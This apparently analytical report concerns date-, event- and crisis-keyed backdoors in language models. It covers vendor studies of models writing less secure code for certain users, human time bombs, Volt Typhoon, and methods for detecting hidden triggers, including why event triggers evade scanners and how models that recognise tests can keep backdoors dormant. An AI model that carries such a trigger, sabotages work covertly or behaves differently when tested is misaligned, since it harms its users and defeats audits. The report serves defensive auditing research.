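CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have given the model negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which could then have affected its work on unrelated tasks. The firm compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. It says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

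The size of the effect fits this explanation better than it fits a planted rule. In the year-keyed Llama models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, the trigger raised the share of flawed code from about 10% to more than 90%. The Tibet phrase affected only about one answer in twelve, so a saboteur who wanted a flaw in one particular Tibetan system would usually fail. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention would also be unlikely to make the model refuse openly.

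A backdoor needs an attacker who chose the behaviour, and CrowdStrike found no evidence of one. The small effect doesn't rule out intent, since an attacker might prefer a behaviour that nobody notices. The result also has no connection with time. Tibet is always a sensitive topic, and the phrase about "the South China Sea disputes", which CrowdStrike also tested, refers to a long-running disagreement, not the start of a crisis.

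### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In June 2026, Booz Allen, a US consulting firm with large government contracts, reported a bigger effect. Its *What's in America's Code?* compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the example behind the main result, the models had to build an administration console, either for no particular customer or for a US government agency.

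Naming the agency raised the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by at most 20%, and one rose by only 5%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen says many of the flaws were in code that looked correct. It also says it has no proof of intent and did not see models insert backdoors, by which it means secret ways into the finished program.

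Details in Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* make the main result harder to interpret. The firm carried out 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the gap to refusals. If a model refused some tasks more often for one customer than for another, the scored answers for the two customers would cover different mixes of tasks. An even split would also leave only seven or eight scored answers for each pairing of model and customer phrase, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. The split was uneven because the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it doesn't say how many answers the 130% figure is based on.

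The comparison also lacks an obvious control. A model might write longer, more complicated code for any government agency, and so make more mistakes. Booz Allen included a Chinese government agency among its 27 test conditions, which could have settled this, but the published results don't include that score.

Other tests in the same study used longer descriptions of the user. The neutral description was a single line about a senior software engineer, while the American one was a paragraph about classified systems, security reviews and named US security standards. A difference in results could come from the security language as easily as from the nationality.

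Booz Allen's account of refusals is inconsistent. The firm wrote pairs of tasks for US agencies, one about China and a matching one about Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version. But the chart, as described in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, shows the Chinese models' average refusal rates ranging from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax, compared with 2% for Claude. At 8%, DeepSeek cannot have refused every China task.

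Help Net Security also points out that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. This is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's conclusion that Chinese models write less secure code in general. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, mentions experts who question the methodology but doesn't name them or describe their objections.

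Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI evaluation and government technology services, promotes its own testing platform in the report, and recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models. That is a reason to want an independent replication with the raw counts, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Unlike Booz Allen, Matsuoka treats a developer's nationality as no evidence either way about whether a model has a backdoor.

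One of Booz Allen's examples suggests how a model could write worse code without anyone planning it. When MiniMax was asked for air-defense code, its reasoning included a reference to a rule against helping with military work, but it wrote the code anyway, using six software libraries that don't exist. A model trained to avoid a topic may do worse work on it, although one example can't establish this.

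### A repeat test with working attacks

Hirundo, a company that sells a service for changing model behaviour, ran a more controlled test of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). The model had to build the same web service each time, one that stores users' secrets. Testers ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits. They counted an app as hackable only if at least one attack succeeded, so the result did not depend on a language model's judgement.

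Hirundo also compared two defence contractors and found that apps for the US one were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the study, gives the rates as 70% and 59%. With 190 apps for each customer, the gap is about 21 apps, and chance would produce one that large roughly 2% of the time. The effect is probably real in this model, but it is far smaller than Booz Allen's 130%. It also matters less to a buyer than the 59% rate, because most of the apps were hackable even for the Chinese contractor.

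Luria reports that even when the prompt asked for secure code, testers could still break into the US contractor's apps 27% more often than into a neutral customer's, although this part of the test used only 70 apps per prompt.

Hirundo then changed the weights to remove the model's alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, and the coding differences disappeared. Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. The result also supports CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training affects code as a side effect, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate rule, which the same procedure might also have removed. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than CrowdStrike or Booz Allen made.

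The foreign ministry's adviser model could treat some countries' affairs differently even if no attacker is involved. Staff could look for this in March by asking the model the same question about several countries, because the topic alone is enough to produce the difference.

### Time bombs in ordinary software

Programmers have planted date triggers in ordinary software for decades, and courts have convicted some of them. Tim Lloyd was a network administrator at Omega Engineering, a US maker of measuring instruments, until the company dismissed him in July 1996. Three weeks later, an employee logged in and set off commands that deleted the programs running the factory's machines. Investigators recovered a few lines of code that made the deletion conditional on the date 30 July 1996. A jury convicted Lloyd in 2000. The trial judge ordered a new trial, but a federal appeals court restored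 the conviction in 2001.

In a more recent case, the trigger was an event. Davis Lu, a software developer at the manufacturer Eaton, wrote a program that checked whether his own account was still active in the company's directory. When Eaton disabled the account in 2019, the program locked thousands of employees out of their systems. A US court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in 2025.

Both men attacked their own employers. In November 2025, the software-security company Socket reported time bombs aimed at strangers, in nine malicious packages on NuGet, a public library of code for Microsoft's .NET platform. Someone using the name "shanhai666" had published the packages in 2023 and 2024, and developers had downloaded them about 9,500 times. Most of the code worked as advertised, so developers had little reason to look further.

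Several of the packages handled database queries. After a set date, such as 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028, each query had a 20% chance of shutting down the program that made it, so a program that made ten queries had about an 89% chance of crashing. A developer who installed the package in 2024 might have left the company by then, and the random crashes would look like an ordinary fault.

Another package, for industrial controllers, could shut down the program using it right away, and would stop doing so on 6 June 2028. It also had a delay trigger that, between 30 and 90 minutes after the program started, began making 80% of the program's commands to the controller fail without an error message.

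The NuGet packages show that someone was willing to prepare sabotage several years in advance and spread it to unknown users. They are much weaker evidence that a language model could do the same, because these programs read the date from the computer's clock and did not have to work it out. Lu's program similarly checked the company directory to see whether his account was active.

Socket found the dates years in advance by examining the code. A model's weights contain no comparable line of code, so an investigator can read every number in a model file without learning that it contains a rule about 2027. A hidden rule is therefore harder to find in a model than in ordinary code, and harder for its author to check.

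### Access to infrastructure held for a crisis

Governments have a stronger motive than a dismissed employee to prepare for a particular crisis. The clearest public accusation concerns Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group began entering infrastructure networks in Guam and the mainland United States in mid-2021. In May 2023, Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

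In March 2024, CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, published a firmer assessment by US agencies that Volt Typhoon was seeking positions in computer networks for disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States". The group relies on "living off the land", or using legitimate tools already on a network instead of bringing its own malware. This leaves fewer traces for ordinary security software to find.

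CISA's *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* describes simultaneous Chinese attacks on transport, telecommunications, power and water that would spread panic and discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. Such an attack would be most useful near the start of a conflict, before American forces had moved.

Officials have differed about how well the campaign worked. Kristina Walter, director of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said at a conference in New York that it was not successful at persisting in critical infrastructure (HSToday, *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*). But in May 2026, CISA opened a web page called CI Fortify, which, according to The Washington Times (2026), stated that Chinese hackers had successfully placed malware and access points across critical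 infrastructure.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA advises operators to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the networks that control physical equipment. It recommends isolation and recovery, which limit the damage even if operators have not found every intruder.

Private researchers reported further evidence in October 2026. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes "Silent Train", a system of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon replaces rapidly and has used to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the operation spanned three years and cites sources who said it also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

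China denies involvement in Volt Typhoon. US officials who met Chinese representatives privately in December 2024 interpreted some of their ambiguous remarks as an indirect admission and a warning about American support for Taiwan. The US assessment that the hackers were preparing for sabotage is also an inference, because access to a water company's network could be used for spying too. US agencies argue that spying alone does not explain the choice of targets, since many of them hold little information worth stealing.

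### From human operators to a hidden rule

If the American assessment is right, at least one state has prepared for years to cause disruption at the start of a specific crisis. Such a state would have a motive to use a crisis trigger, and the NuGet packages are a precedent for delaying an attack by several years. Neither case shows that an attacker could train a model to recognise the right moment.

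Volt Typhoon avoids that problem because people decide when to act. An operator with access to a power company's network can read the news, receive an order and act, or hold back if the crisis ends. The October findings suggest that the operator can also replace access that a defender removes. A rule in a model's weights has to work correctly the first time because no one is there to correct it.

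A state with live access to a system has little need for a backdoor that recognises a crisis, because it can send a secret phrase or issue a command. An automatic trigger becomes attractive when the attacker can't reach the target, such as a model used as an adviser on a closed government network.

Unlike cutting off a town's electricity, giving slanted advice works only if officials believe it, and they may be most suspicious of a foreign supplier's model when a crisis with that country begins.

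### Whether anyone has confirmed a case

As of early December 2026, no public evidence confirms that an attacker has planted a backdoor keyed to a date, event or crisis in a deployed language model. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the full sequence from dormant implant to mass destructive action. Parts of the sequence have happened separately, including self-spreading malicious packages and AI agents that crossed the boundaries their operators had set.

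Matsuoka was looking for a complete attack, so his not finding one doesn't settle whether a smaller backdoor exists. He grades the evidence for each part of an attack by its source. Level A is a controlled experiment, level B is troubling behaviour in a real product without proof of malice, level C requires a confirmed malicious artefact or real harm, and level D is conjecture. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder results fit level B. The NuGet packages would be level C for malicious software, but they are not evidence about a learned rule.

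Some released models contain triggers that their developers planted, such as the Latin phrases in the Gaperon models. These cases show that a planted trigger can remain in a model that anyone can download, but none involves malice or a trigger activated by time.

The most relevant later document is a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. After a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models, the committees warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They added that a company can download, adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin, so a buyer may not know which original model to test.

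That warning identifies a weakness in testing, not a backdoor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions no confirmed case in its account of the committees' findings. The committees' recommendations include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The report has a classified annex, so the US government may know more than is public.

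The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that none exist. A trigger set for 2028 would not yet have caused an incident, and an AI adviser that had already given slanted advice might have left no evidence except a poor decision. Officials who suspected a backdoor would have to show that the model's answers changed with the condition, that a clean copy's answers did not, and that someone had intended the change. CrowdStrike and Hirundo produced evidence of the first for certain topics, but nobody has publicly shown all three for a date or a crisis.

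## Experiments in finding a dormant trigger

To show that a model's answers change with a date or a crisis, an investigator first has to find the condition that changes them. Some methods need only the model. Others require the investigator to know what the hidden behaviour looks like, or to guess the trigger and test it.

### Scanning a model without any clues

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a four-step scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of models to memorise some of their training examples during fine-tuning. The backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

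A scanner can search for a trigger by getting the model to leak its fine-tuning data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes a question, and often an answer, that may closely match an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how the model chooses its words. For the year-keyed code models, between 42% and 51% of the leaked texts contained the line "Current year: 2024".

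To find recurring strings, the scanner groups similar texts, picks out short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping runs. It keeps the strings from the largest group.

**Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate *x* then receives a score, averaged over the set of prompts *P*:

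$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]
$$

The first term measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, this attention is unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second term measures the variety of the output, which usually drops when a backdoor activates. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the balance between the terms. A low total is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

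Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate trigger. For models that might repeat a fixed phrase, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are to one another. It flags the model if a candidate shifts this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code models, it flags any candidate that more than doubles the share of flawed code.

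The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed abusive phrase, and five of the six code models with triggers keyed to the year. Two earlier detectors did worse on the fixed-phrase models, even though one of them needed to know the exact phrase in advance. In three of the scanner's five misses on these models, its best candidate was part of the abusive phrase rather than the trigger. In the other two, and in the code model it missed, the scanner lost the trigger at the second step.

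The 41 models come from seven model types, but all have the same trigger, the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The experiment therefore covers two triggers in total, this one and the year line. The last step needs more information than the first three, because the tester has to choose a measure that suits the hidden behaviour. For example, measuring the similarity between answers or counting security flaws would not reveal that an adviser had begun to recommend waiting.

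Many of the backdoored models also responded to fragments of their trigger, so the scanner didn't always have to recover the whole string. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What no false alarms in 13 models can show

The scanner raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. This is a small sample, and the shortcut 3/*n* from the theory of clean test results is slightly too high for it, so the exact calculation is better:

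$$
(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1-0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21
$$

A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would have a 5% chance of passing this test. The paper reports results on clean models only for the similarity measure, so it gives no false alarm rate for the code measure.

The uncertainty matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose a public library holds 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find. With a detection rate *d* of 88%, a false alarm rate *f* and a backdoored share *π* of 0.1%, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

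$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}
$$

| False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |

All three rates are compatible with the result on 13 models. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

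A false alarm from this scanner takes fairly little work to investigate, though, because it comes with a candidate trigger. An auditor can add the candidate to the start of a few hundred new questions and see how the model answers. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm was a version of Llama 2. Its candidate trigger, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, made its answers unusually similar to one another. Anyone who read those answers could probably have seen that they were harmless.

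### Why fixed strings are easier to find than events

The second step depends on the same string of characters recurring. Every poisoned example for the year-keyed models contained the same line, which made it stand out. An attacker who wanted a model to recognise a border crisis would have to train it on many differently worded descriptions. The leaked texts might then share only common words such as "border" and "troops", none of which would necessarily activate the rule on its own.

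The third step is similarly limited because it tests sequences of at most ten tokens, and a model might need a whole paragraph to conclude that a crisis has started. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and left those that depend on context for later work. In its announcement of the research, Microsoft says the scanner works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

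The first step might still be useful by itself. If a model leaked dozens of invented cables about one border, a human reader could notice the theme even if no string recurred. This would work only if the model had memorised the cables. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation, as reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

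### Comparing a model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method that also needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but never sees the hidden rule in operation. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their internal states differ most. For a prompt *x*, one version of the score adds up the distance between the two models' states *h* at every layer *l*:

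$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert
$$

A second version compares only the direction of the states, and the figures below come from that version.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts, on different subjects, for every suspect model. They measured how near the top of the ranking the groups most closely related to the trigger came, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

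The method is useful for event triggers because the models also differ on related subjects. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotation, but they still scored about six standard deviations above the average group. A ministry that tested a model with an invented crisis might therefore get a warning even if the crisis only resembled the attacker's condition.

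Another of the eight models is fairly similar to a slanted adviser. It favoured redistribution of wealth only when the prompt both claimed a connection with the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Its ranking score was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Prompts that met both conditions scored about seven standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The gap between triggers and near misses was clear, though it was the smallest among the eight models.

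Results were weaker for political censorship, which no attacker had planted for the experiment. An older DeepSeek model scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order, and neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. CrowdStrike suggests that insecure code developed as a side effect of political training. If a crisis rule developed the same way, this method might barely detect it.

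The output is a ranking, so about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% for any model, clean or not, and a person has to decide whether any of them point to a backdoor. The researchers also deliberately added a few groups to the pool that were close to the triggers. Without such groups, the tester would depend on finding related prompts in a general collection. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires fine-tuning a new imitation, which takes more compute for larger models.

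A ministry that used this method would need to keep crisis cables out of the prompts used to train the imitation and save them for the second set, where the tester compares the models. If cables in the training prompts activated the rule, the imitation would learn it too, and the difference between the models would disappear.

When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to resist this comparison as well, its backdoor's activation rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. This suggests that an attacker can't easily hide the difference and keep the backdoor dependable, although the researchers tested this on only one of their models.

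### Working backwards from a known behaviour

An auditor may have a good idea of what an attacker would want a model to do without knowing when the model would do it. A foreign ministry, for instance, could reasonably worry that a model would advise it to wait. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether knowing the behavior is enough to recover a semantic trigger. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a set reply when such a trigger appeared. The models gave that reply to 91 to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of prompts without it, with each rate measured on 100 prompts.

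The methods start with prompts that do not contain the trigger and calculate which of the model's internal features, if strengthened, would make the known reply more likely. Each feature has an automatically written label, such as "astrological signs", so the labels of the features with the largest effect may reveal the trigger.

| Trigger to find | What the tester knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anything about fruit | A refusal that mentions fruit | Found |
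| Fruit and snow sports together | A reply that mentions both | Found |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A reply that mentions pseudoscience | Found in a blind test |
| A peanut allergy | The model warns some people about bananas | Not found |
| The planet Mars | The model names the moons Phobos and Deimos | A related feature in one of three layers, among unrelated ones |

The second row is most relevant to a crisis trigger, which would also combine conditions, such as a particular country and the start of fighting. One method found the two parts in turn, identifying snow with ordinary prompts and then fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. Another method found both at once.

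In the blind test, one researcher built the model and another looked for the trigger, knowing only the reply it produced. The model's internal features gave the second researcher a list of possibilities, including personal relationships, medical conditions and astrology. The researcher still had to test prompts that combined these in different ways to see which produced the reply.

The replies in the first three rows strongly hint at the triggers. For example, a refusal that cites a dislike of fruit nearly reveals that fruit is the trigger. The researchers therefore regard these successes as weak evidence, although they did recover fruit from the words "I won't answer" alone. In the last two rows, where the model had learned an association in a more natural way, the methods found internal changes that produced the known answer but did not reveal the condition behind it. The group has since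 stopped working on the problem.

*ContextBench* includes a test closer to an event trigger, using its model keyed to 2023 news headlines. The researchers knew the model's hidden phrase and used two automated search methods that change a prompt one token at a time to make the phrase more likely. They then scored, from 0 to 10, how well 50 of the resulting prompts matched the description of the trigger. The better method averaged 1.1 and the other scored 0.

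Single tokens were sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. A few prompts contained useful clues, including references to Ukraine, Russia and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Others mentioned the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, which did not appear in the examples used to train the backdoor. An auditor who read these prompts might have suspected a link with recent news, but could not have identified the date from them.

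The same search found a one-token password in only 5.1% of attempts and never found one of two or three tokens. The search gets no signal that it is getting closer until it has the whole password. A condition that requires several facts at once could cause the same problem, unless the model responds partly to each fact, as it apparently did with fruit and snow.

### Training a model to describe its trigger

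A backdoored model might also be able to state its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that two backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters could not do this when simply asked. They then trained models with five different backdoors to do it. One backdoor used a version of the year trigger and made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write flawed code after the line "Current year: 2024".

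The researchers first train the model on reversed fine-tuning examples, in which it sees an answer and has to produce the question that led to it. They then repeatedly ask the model to propose a trigger, attach each proposal to ten prompts, and use another language model to judge how often the hidden behaviour appears. Proposals that produce the behaviour earn a reward, with a bonus for being short, and the training makes similar proposals more likely.

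After the first stage, the models' guesses hardly overlapped with the true triggers. After the second, the best of five guesses had an average overlap of 0.54 to 1.00, depending on the backdoor, where 1 is an exact match. For four of the five backdoors, the improvement came suddenly. The year-keyed model improved more gradually because it kept finding other phrases that also led to flawed code.

The researchers then retrained each backdoored model to behave normally when its suspected triggers appeared. For the year-keyed model, this reduced the share of flawed code after the trigger from 54% to zero. Three other methods left it between 36% and 48%.

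These results are strong, but the tester had a lot of help. They already knew the hidden behaviour, and the first stage used training data that included the poisoned examples, though these were not labelled as poisoned. A company checking its own fine-tuning data could do this, but a ministry that buys a finished model usually could not. In a further test without the first stage, the second stage failed. In the year experiment, the researchers also told the model in its instructions that the trigger indicates whether it is in training or in use, which makes a date a more obvious guess.

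The reward for brevity declines steadily up to 20 tokens and then quickly approaches zero. This suits a short trigger such as "Current year: 2024", but it creates a further difficulty for event triggers because describing a crisis may take many more tokens. The method has no reported test on a trigger that varies in wording.

### Recognising a trigger that is already known

Other methods need examples of the trigger from the start. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2024 that probes of a model's internal state could accurately distinguish backdoored from normal behaviour.

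In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) studied how fine-tuning changes a model's internal state. A model with 360 million parameters learned to write unsafe database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. Kumar ran the same prompts through the model before and after this training, subtracted one internal state from the other, and broke the difference into thousands of features. The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none without it (100% precision). Analysing both states together without subtracting them mostly failed.

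Both percentages depend on how Kumar defined "active". The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger, and each feature counted as active on the 125 prompts (5%) where it was strongest. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, or 25%. Kumar found that the 125 prompts where one feature was strongest all contained the trigger, and both the 100% precision and the 25% follow from that.

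Kumar picked that feature from thousands by checking which one best matched the known trigger. An auditor who did not know the trigger could not choose the feature this way, and would also need a copy of the model from before the backdoor was planted. The method would be more useful after an incident, when investigators had some suspicious inputs and wanted to look for similar ones.

### Trying different dates

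The simplest approach is to guess the trigger and try it, for instance by changing only the date in the system prompt and comparing the answers. A single date in 2028 would be enough to test for a rule that applies from October 2027 onwards, but if the rule applies in only one month, the tester would have to try one date in every month, or 120 dates to cover ten years.

Trying many dates can produce false alarms. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine ordinary models with every date in 2024 in *Dating the Model*. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on coding and 14 on mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which they tested with only one week of dates, varied by up to 4 points. A tester who tries 365 dates and investigates the worst one will therefore nearly always find something that looks suspicious, even in a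 clean model.

The same study suggests a way to address this problem. A date that lowered a model's score on one set of questions was no more likely than chance to lower it on another, and the dates that lowered scores were not the same across models. A tester could therefore use one set of questions to find the most suspicious date and a new set to check it. In a clean model, the effect should mostly disappear on the new set. A working date trigger should produce the same kind of change again, and a rule that applies from a certain day onward should also produce it on later dates.

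The tester also has to control the date in the tools used for scoring. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date altered the verdicts of a language model used as a judge, and affected whether a monitor of a model's internal state raised an alarm. If the ministry uses a second model to judge whether the adviser's recommendations are too cautious, the tester should give that second model the same date throughout. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a change in the second model's verdicts for a change in the adviser's recommendations.

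These tests cover stated dates much better than implied ones, because changing the date in the prompt often leaves the implied year close to the training cutoff, as van Adrichem and colleagues found. Testing for a rule that depends on indirect clues requires an input in which everything appears to come from the later date, including file names, software versions and references to recent events.

### Inventing the news

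Invented news can supply those clues and also test for event triggers. The ministry might write a set of cables in which troops cross a border, and a matching set in which the same troops stay in their barracks. If the adviser recommends waiting only in the first set, and a clean model given the same cables shows no such difference, the ministry has evidence of a rule tied to the event. The clean model is needed because a border crossing is a legitimate reason for advice to change.

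A tester can use real news for some test inputs. Months usually pass between a model's training cutoff and its purchase, so its training data doesn't include headlines from that period. Those headlines would activate the news-keyed model in *ContextBench*, for example. If a trigger depends on an event that hasn't happened yet, the tester has to guess the event.

Adding scenarios improves the odds of a match, but by less than it would if the scenarios were independent. If each invented crisis independently had a 5% chance of matching the attacker's condition, 20 would give a 64% chance of at least one match, and 59 would give 95%. In practice, the same few people would write all the cables and would probably overlook the same possibilities. Asking officials from different departments to write them separately would help more than asking one team for twice as many.

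### When the model recognises a test

Even the right scenario may fail if the model detects that it is artificial. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

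An attacker might have trained the model to keep its backdoor inactive during tests. Even without that training, the backdoor might stay inactive because the model takes an invented cable for fiction, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did with real news.

A backdoor can be much harder to find if the model recognises tests. Suppose a rule activates on 95% of real crisis cables but stays inactive whenever the model takes a cable for a test, which happens with 80% of invented ones. It then activates on only 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, of the invented cables. To have a 95% chance of seeing the hidden behaviour, the tester needs 15 matching cables instead of one. If the model recognises all the invented cables by a shared feature, such as an invented country or an unusually tidy style, adding more of them will not reveal the behaviour.

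Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These findings are reassuring about models in general, but they don't rule out a backdoor that someone has deliberately made dependent on recognising a test.

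Testers have two ways to reduce the chance that a model recognizes a test. EvalDetectBench measures how easily models can identify a particular set of prompts as an evaluation, so a ministry could check its invented cables before relying on them. With access to the weights, it could also try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal state so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

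The table compares the methods as a buyer would have to use them. "Weights" means access to the model's files, which suppliers of closed models do not normally provide.

| Method | Access and knowledge needed | Triggers covered | Measured result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for leaked training data | Weights | Fixed strings, including a stated year | Detected 36 of 41 fixed-phrase models and 5 of 6 code models | Varied descriptions of an event may share no string |
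| Comparison with an imitation | Weights and a clean public model | Mostly topics and situations | Ranking scores of 0.40–0.85 for eight backdoored models, against 0.16–0.31 at random | Gives a ranking, not a verdict |
| Search through internal features | Weights and the hidden behaviour | Topics, including two combined | Found three simple triggers | Failed in both more realistic settings |
| Automated search for a triggering prompt | Weights and the hidden behaviour | Short strings and recent news | Scored 1.1 out of 10 on the news trigger | Gets little signal from partial matches |
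| Training the model to state its trigger | Weights, the hidden behaviour and the poisoned training data | Short strings, including a stated year | Overlap of 0.54–1.00 with the true trigger | A buyer rarely has the training data |
| Features of the change made by fine-tuning | Weights, the earlier model and examples of the trigger | A stated year | 100% precision, 25% of triggers caught | The tester must already know the trigger |
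| Changed dates | Control of the date in the prompt | Stated dates | Clean models vary by up to 14 points over a year | The implied year may not move |
| Invented news | Ordinary use of the model | Events and implied dates that the tester guesses | No detection rate in these studies | The guess may be wrong, or the model may recognise the test |

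## Could a trigger be tied to the start of a particular crisis?

A tester who uses invented news to check a model for a trigger has to guess which event the attacker chose. The attacker has a similar difficulty, because the model must respond to an event that nobody could describe exactly when its training ended. Researchers have studied most of the abilities a model would need to do this, but in separate experiments.

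Matsuoka proposes a rule for judging such evidence. Experiments that demonstrate every part of an attack show that each part is feasible, but not that the whole attack has ever happened or that each part would work as often in combination as it did alone. Likewise, several confirmed incidents that each cover a different part of an attack are not a confirmed case of the complete attack.

Success rates can vary greatly between settings, so a result from one may not predict the result in another. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted hidden rules in copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A rule that answered a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence activated about 100% of the time, while a rule that responded to a kind of situation with a reply suited to the conversation activated 69.5% of the time.

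### A blockade of an invented strait

Suppose an adviser model finishes training on 10 January, and a foreign ministry tests it and deploys it in March. On 12 November, ten months after training ended, the fictional state of Velmark blockades the Oresk Strait, also fictional, which carries most of the ministry's country's gas imports. An attacker wants the model to start advising the ministry to wait when the blockade begins, and to keep doing so.

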